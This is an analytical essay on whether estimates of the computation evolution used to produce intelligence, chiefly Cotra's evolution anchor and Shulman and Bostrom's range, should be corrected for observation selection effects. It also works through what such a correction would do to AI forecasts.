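The improbability of **the origin of life** mostly doesn't carry over to engineered search. Computers already copy information almost perfectly. The genetic code and the machinery to read it may have had to arise together, as Prokopenko and colleagues argue, but a programmer can write both. The possible exception is genome organization, which Baum suggests helps evolution search well.

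The improbability of evolving **complex cells** carries over even less. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so engineers do not have to reinvent the molecules that power a cell, whose evolution may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. If only one in a trillion planets with life evolves complex cells, civilizations are very rare, but AI is no harder to build. This matters because the origin of life and complex cells both appear on most published lists of hard steps.

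**Neurons** are a mixed case. Engineers can carry signals with wires, so they don't need a living cell to do it. But Shulman and Bostrom think it somewhat plausible that early neurons posed a design problem that engineers would also face. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they could still omit something important. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one neuron for a second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes a thousand to ten thousand times as many as that. If cognition depends on the finest details, brains are much harder to imitate than they seem. The units in today's AI systems are cruder than any of these models, so what those systems can already do evidently doesn't require such detail.

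The other worry about neurons is Shulman's suggestion that our distant ancestors happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Finding such a design could be hard for engineers too, and they could spend years on an approach that never reaches human level. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people are better than evolution at abandoning a dead end and starting again.

**Human language and culture** are the hardest to judge. Large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, so selection may have favoured human-level intelligence only in rare circumstances. If so, very little of the difficulty carries over, because a programmer can reward intelligence directly. But language may instead depend on a mental mechanism that evolution very rarely produces, and anyone building a mind from scratch would then have to find that mechanism or a substitute.

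### Evidence from AI systems

Engineers have now carried out much of the test of whether engineered search can produce intelligence. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is about 200 trillion times larger. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the disclosure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

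This comparison slightly understates the computation engineers have used, because it counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments and failures that came before it. Companies also keep the size of many of their newest runs secret. A deliberately high estimate can certainly cover both omissions. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, each of which performs around 10^15 operations per second. A hundred such data centres running for ten years would perform about 2 × 10^31 operations, which is still nearly ten orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

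Engineered search is also becoming more efficient. According to figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, better algorithms make each unit of training compute about three times as effective every year.

The resulting systems can do difficult intellectual work. In December 2026, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to discover flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

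If AI research had produced nothing useful, people would still exist and would know that it had failed. Its success therefore counts as ordinary evidence, unlike the evolution of intelligence on Earth, which had to happen for us to be here to observe it.

Suppose someone in 2020 thought engineers had an even chance of building models as capable as today's with 2 × 10^31 FLOP if good designs were fairly easy to find, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance if the search needed about 10^41 FLOP. Seeing what today's models can do should multiply that person's odds that good designs are fairly easy to find by 500. These probabilities are only illustrative.

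Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence hypothesis combines two ideas, that workable designs for intelligence are rare and that almost no planets produce it. Today's AI systems count against the first idea, but the second could still be true because of chemistry, energy or ecology.

### The objection from human training data

Leading AI models start by learning to predict human writing, which gives them much that evolution had to produce from scratch. That writing contains facts, proofs and methods that people took thousands of years to discover, using brains that took about 600 million years to evolve from the first neurons. Learning from it quickly doesn't show that its contents were easy to discover, just as a student who learns calculus in a year hasn't shown that calculus was easy to invent. Engineers also took the basic idea of a neural network from brains. If human brains or language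 arose through extraordinary luck, AI models benefit from that luck, and their training compute doesn't include the search that produced either one.

Observation selection strengthens this objection. Any civilization that builds AI will have its own writing to use as training data, however unlikely that civilization was to evolve. An AI system's success at learning from such writing is therefore much weaker evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve than it first appears.

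The objection has little force for someone who only wants to know how hard AI will be to build, because engineers already have the writing. If language was a hard step, they can skip much of the difficulty by using its results. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know how hard it would be to find intelligence from scratch, or who treats AI as evidence about evolution.

We can estimate the computation behind part of the inheritance. Using Neal's rough figure of 60 billion people born so far, an average of 30 years of life each, and Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, all human thought to date comes to about 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Even after adding the computation used to train an AI model, the total would be less than a millionth of 10^41 FLOP. But this calculation leaves out the evolution of the human brain, which may be the part that depended on luck.

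A better reply is that writing records what people thought but not how their brains work, so engineers still had to find a system that could learn from it. Dogs and parrots hear people talk all their lives and never learn to program. The success of AI models is therefore good evidence that designs capable of learning a wide range of human skills are not extremely rare. It is weaker evidence about designs that could have created language and culture, which may be much harder to find.

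### Learning beyond the text

AI models learn from more than human writing. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. A program that passes its tests can earn a reward even if no person has written one like it.

Developers can see the effect of reinforcement learning because they can measure pretraining separately. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar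 Digital. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

The wider trend is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading companies began focusing on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster rise, and Radar Digital warns that the scores for individual models come from tests with different settings. Still, models have clearly gained abilities without getting much better at predicting what people write.

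This answers only part of the objection, because reinforcement learning on these models starts from a system already trained on human text. A system that began with random guesses would almost never write a working program, so it would have hardly any successes to learn from. People also choose many of the tasks and decide what counts as success.

Systems that learn without human examples have done best in games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and became better than the strongest existing programs at all three. Human examples are therefore not always necessary for superhuman skill. But the rules of a game allow unlimited practice and determine exactly who won, and skill at chess does not extend to other subjects. The leading general-purpose models are still trained first on human text.

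A more direct test would put artificial agents in a simulated world with no human writing and see whether they developed a language and then a culture that improved over generations. If they did so with little compute, that would be strong evidence that this last step does not require a rare design. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the agents might have lacked a good enough brain, or talking might have brought them too little benefit in that world.

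## Checking how published compute estimates handled selection

An evolution-based compute estimate counts the work done on one planet where evolution produced intelligence. Someone making one can assume that Earth was typical, correct for the chance that it was lucky, or leave the question out. Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assumed that Earth was typical. Cotra left the question out of the section on the evolution anchor, and later critics tried to calculate a correction.

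### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the total number of neurons in all animals by starting with 10^19 insects, giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), and multiplying the total by ten to cover all other animals. They considered the resulting 10^25 neurons a high figure because many insects have far smaller brains than fruit flies. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution and finish within one year.

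The compute estimate depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Their least detailed option treats groups of neurons as single units, which takes two or three orders of magnitude less computation than a very simple model of each neuron. Their most detailed option takes up to four orders of magnitude more computation than a realistic electrical model. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies every figure by 10^9.

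| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units (cheapest case) | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the paper's inputs, but based on those inputs the lower end should be 10^34. At 10^31, the computer would perform only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes of simulated time.

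The slip affects one of their conclusions. They reported that ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and said that even a century of this would not close the gap between the fastest supercomputer, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and what the simulation needed. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, just about reaching 10^31 FLOP/s. With the bottom of the range at 10^34, that falls three orders of magnitude short, so their conclusion holds.

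All these figures depend on the assumption that intelligence was not hard to evolve, so the range is the compute needed to rerun Earth's history once. Shulman and Bostrom do not estimate how many reruns would be needed if intelligence was hard to evolve. Anyone who quotes the range without stating the assumption is treating Earth as a typical planet.

### Cotra's anchor and its weight

Cotra reached 10^41 FLOP by counting nematode worms instead of insects. A nematode of the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per animal allows roughly one operation per synapse per second. The total is within a factor of about three of the lowest-compute case in the table above, but this agreement depends on assuming that a neuron takes little compute to simulate. With the realistic electrical model, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total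 more than six orders of magnitude above Cotra's.

The evolution anchor is one of six hypotheses that Cotra combined into a forecast. Each gives a range for the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
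| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any of the six predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

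The anchor's own section estimates how much computation nervous systems performed and how human-designed algorithms might compare with natural selection. It has no term for the success probability *p*, so it does not address whether a second Earth, given the same amount of computation, would have produced intelligent life.

Cotra did consider lowering the estimate, because engineers could, for example, simulate smaller populations and reward intelligence more directly than survival in the wild does. Cotra gave several reasons for leaving it at 10^41 anyway. One was simplicity, since this was the hypothesis Cotra had spent the least time on. Another was that the estimate might already be too low, because it omits the forerunners of neurons and the compute needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon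 estimate, which would be odd for a hypothesis that assumes our search methods are less efficient than today's training methods. Finally, some AI researchers would expect to need much more compute than evolution used, and Cotra wanted to give their view substantial weight.

Cotra called it an easy fudge to leave the estimate unadjusted and let possible reductions in compute offset possible omissions. The estimate may also omit Earth's luck in evolving intelligence, and nobody can tell whether the reductions are large enough to offset that too. If engineers could cut the compute by five orders of magnitude, that would roughly cancel a selection correction of the same size.

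The 10 per cent weight on "none of these" could also cover some of the luck, but Cotra chose it for other reasons. One was that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation than Cotra's estimate for one second of evolution, yet could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra thought a weight of 25 per cent was defensible but did not see how 50 per cent could be.

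A comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* points out that Cotra presents the anchors as rival hypotheses rather than as six best estimates. A forecaster can therefore correct for selection either by raising the evolution anchor or by leaving it at 10^41 and shifting some of its weight to "none of these". The other five hypotheses don't need this correction, because they start from the size of the brain or the genome, which people can measure without knowing how long evolution would usually take to produce either.

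### The corrections that critics proposed

Forecasts that used evolution to bound the compute needed for AI had mostly ignored observation selection effects, although Shulman and Bostrom had published their argument about them in 2012. Ahuja and Schmidt refer readers to Mark Xu's shorter account of that argument.

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil applied the problem of selection effects to Cotra's evolution anchor. One person in the discussion suggested a mild adjustment, with a 10 per cent chance each that the anchor should be ten times higher or ten times lower. Erdil objected that the absence of visible civilizations suggests evolution on Earth was lucky, unless some of the Great Filter is still ahead of us.

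The same discussion contains a different estimate of evolution's computation, 10^45 FLOP, which Erdil based on energy. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, Earth's budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

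- two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two or three because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy
- two or three because most of the energy played no part in evolution

These deductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 over a billion years. Erdil's figure is towards the top of that range.

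The 10^45 estimate is also four orders of magnitude above Cotra's, so it could cover computation on Earth that Cotra may have missed. The margin does not account for the possibility that Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence, because every planet where evolution failed would have had its own energy budget. A forecaster who accepts 10^45 still has to decide whether to correct it for selection.

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the anchor and estimated how much each would change it. Their range for the selection correction, zero to six orders of magnitude, is based on Erdil's arguments. Neither end of the range is well supported. The lower end relies on the mistaken claim that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step, and the upper end assumes that the hard steps were equally hard. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's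 model.

Ahuja and Schmidt also revised the energy estimate, starting from the rate at which a human brain or a whole human body turns energy into computation instead of from Landauer's minimum. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's rate and 2 × 10^40 with the body's, and regard both as conservative upper limits.

Those limits depend on a strong assumption about where Earth's energy went. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A total of 6 × 10^40 FLOP therefore implies that only about one joule in three million went into computation. That may well be true, since very little sunlight ends up powering a brain, but relying on it makes the figure an estimate of how much computation animals did, not a firm upper limit. The figure also doesn't account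 for planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

Sempere argued that Cotra's anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be as complex as the brains inside it. Using Sempere's examples, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that running a detailed simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10^29. Either would add almost nothing to the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

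But a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 animals. If each copy held a thousand, 10^18 copies would be needed, and the environment would take about 5 × 10^45 FLOP. At the far extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt estimate would take 10^60 FLOP. These estimates are for rerunning Earth's history once, so any correction for luck would multiply them too.

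### Later forecasts

Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source people relied on for AI timelines, after their own judgement. They also note that it influenced a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson. A model that takes its compute requirements from Cotra's report also shares the anchor's omission of selection, unless its author corrects for it.

By 2023, however, Ahuja and Schmidt thought the report had become less informative, because forecasters could extrapolate from progress in AI systems. These extrapolations don't need to be corrected for the possibility that Earth was unusually lucky, because they don't rely on evolution's success as evidence.

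In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten later judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible and that most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Correcting the original forecast for selection effects would have made it later, which was the wrong direction.

The rate of algorithmic progress mattered much more. Epoch AI explains that Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two or three years, or improve by a factor of about 16 over a decade. At the threefold yearly improvement that Astral Codex Ten reports, the factor would be about 59,000. That is 3.6 orders of magnitude higher, a difference nearly as large as a four-order selection correction. Faster progress also lowers the compute needed under all six hypotheses, while the selection correction raises it under only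 one.

### The estimates compared

Correcting for luck would raise every estimate in the table, or leave it unchanged if *p* is close to 1. Each estimate is a total for the entire evolutionary period it covers.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP | Treatment of selection | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons in all animals | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51, recalculated from their inputs | Discussed at length, but assumed away in the calculation | None given |
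| Cotra | Operations by all nervous systems | 10^41 | Absent from the anchor's own section | None given |
| Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy could support | 10^45 | Raised as a possibly fatal problem | 20 orders of magnitude divided by the number of hard steps |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, review of criticisms | Cotra's count, corrected for luck | 10^41 to 10^47 | Included | Zero to six orders of magnitude |
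| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy estimates | Earth's energy, converted at the rate of a brain or body | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | Not included | None given |

### What a correction would have done to Cotra's forecast

Epoch AI reports that Cotra's model gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 78 per cent chance by 2100. The evolution anchor had a weight of 10 per cent, so correcting it could have lowered either figure by at most 10 percentage points.

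We can roughly estimate the likely effect from how much computation developers could afford. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it was a million times lower, and that spending on a training run would eventually level off at 1 per cent of the largest economy. If that economy grows by 3 per cent a year and algorithms become at most 100,000 times more efficient, developers could afford the equivalent of about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms by 2050, and 10^40 by 2100.

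The table treats Cotra's very wide range for the evolution anchor as a bell curve centred on 10^41 FLOP, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and then moves the centre up.

| Correction to the anchor | Anchor's contribution by 2050 (percentage points) | Forecast for 2050 | Anchor's contribution by 2100 (percentage points) | Forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 47% | 4.2 | 78% |
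| Four orders of magnitude | 0.4 | 46% | 1.6 | 75% |
| Six orders of magnitude | 0.1 | 46% | 0.8 | 75% |

The date by which transformative AI became more likely than not would have moved from 2052 to about 2053. The effect is small partly because the forecast was already so uncertain. The model's estimates of the compute required span about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

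The correction would have mattered even less to the decision the forecast was meant to inform. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years. On the same assumptions, the evolution anchor contributes less than half a percentage point to the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036, so removing the anchor would hardly have changed the answer.

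A larger weight on "none of these" would have changed the forecast more. At 25 per cent, the highest weight Cotra called defensible, and with the weights on the six hypotheses reduced in proportion, the forecast would have fallen to 39 per cent for 2050 and 65 per cent for 2100. But Earth's luck is not a reason to reduce all six weights, because only the evolution anchor depends on how much search evolution needed.

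Selection matters much more to a sceptic who rejects the other five hypotheses and relies on the evolution anchor alone. On the assumptions above, this sceptic would put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 42 per cent with no correction for selection, 16 per cent with a correction of four orders of magnitude, and 8 per cent with a correction of six.
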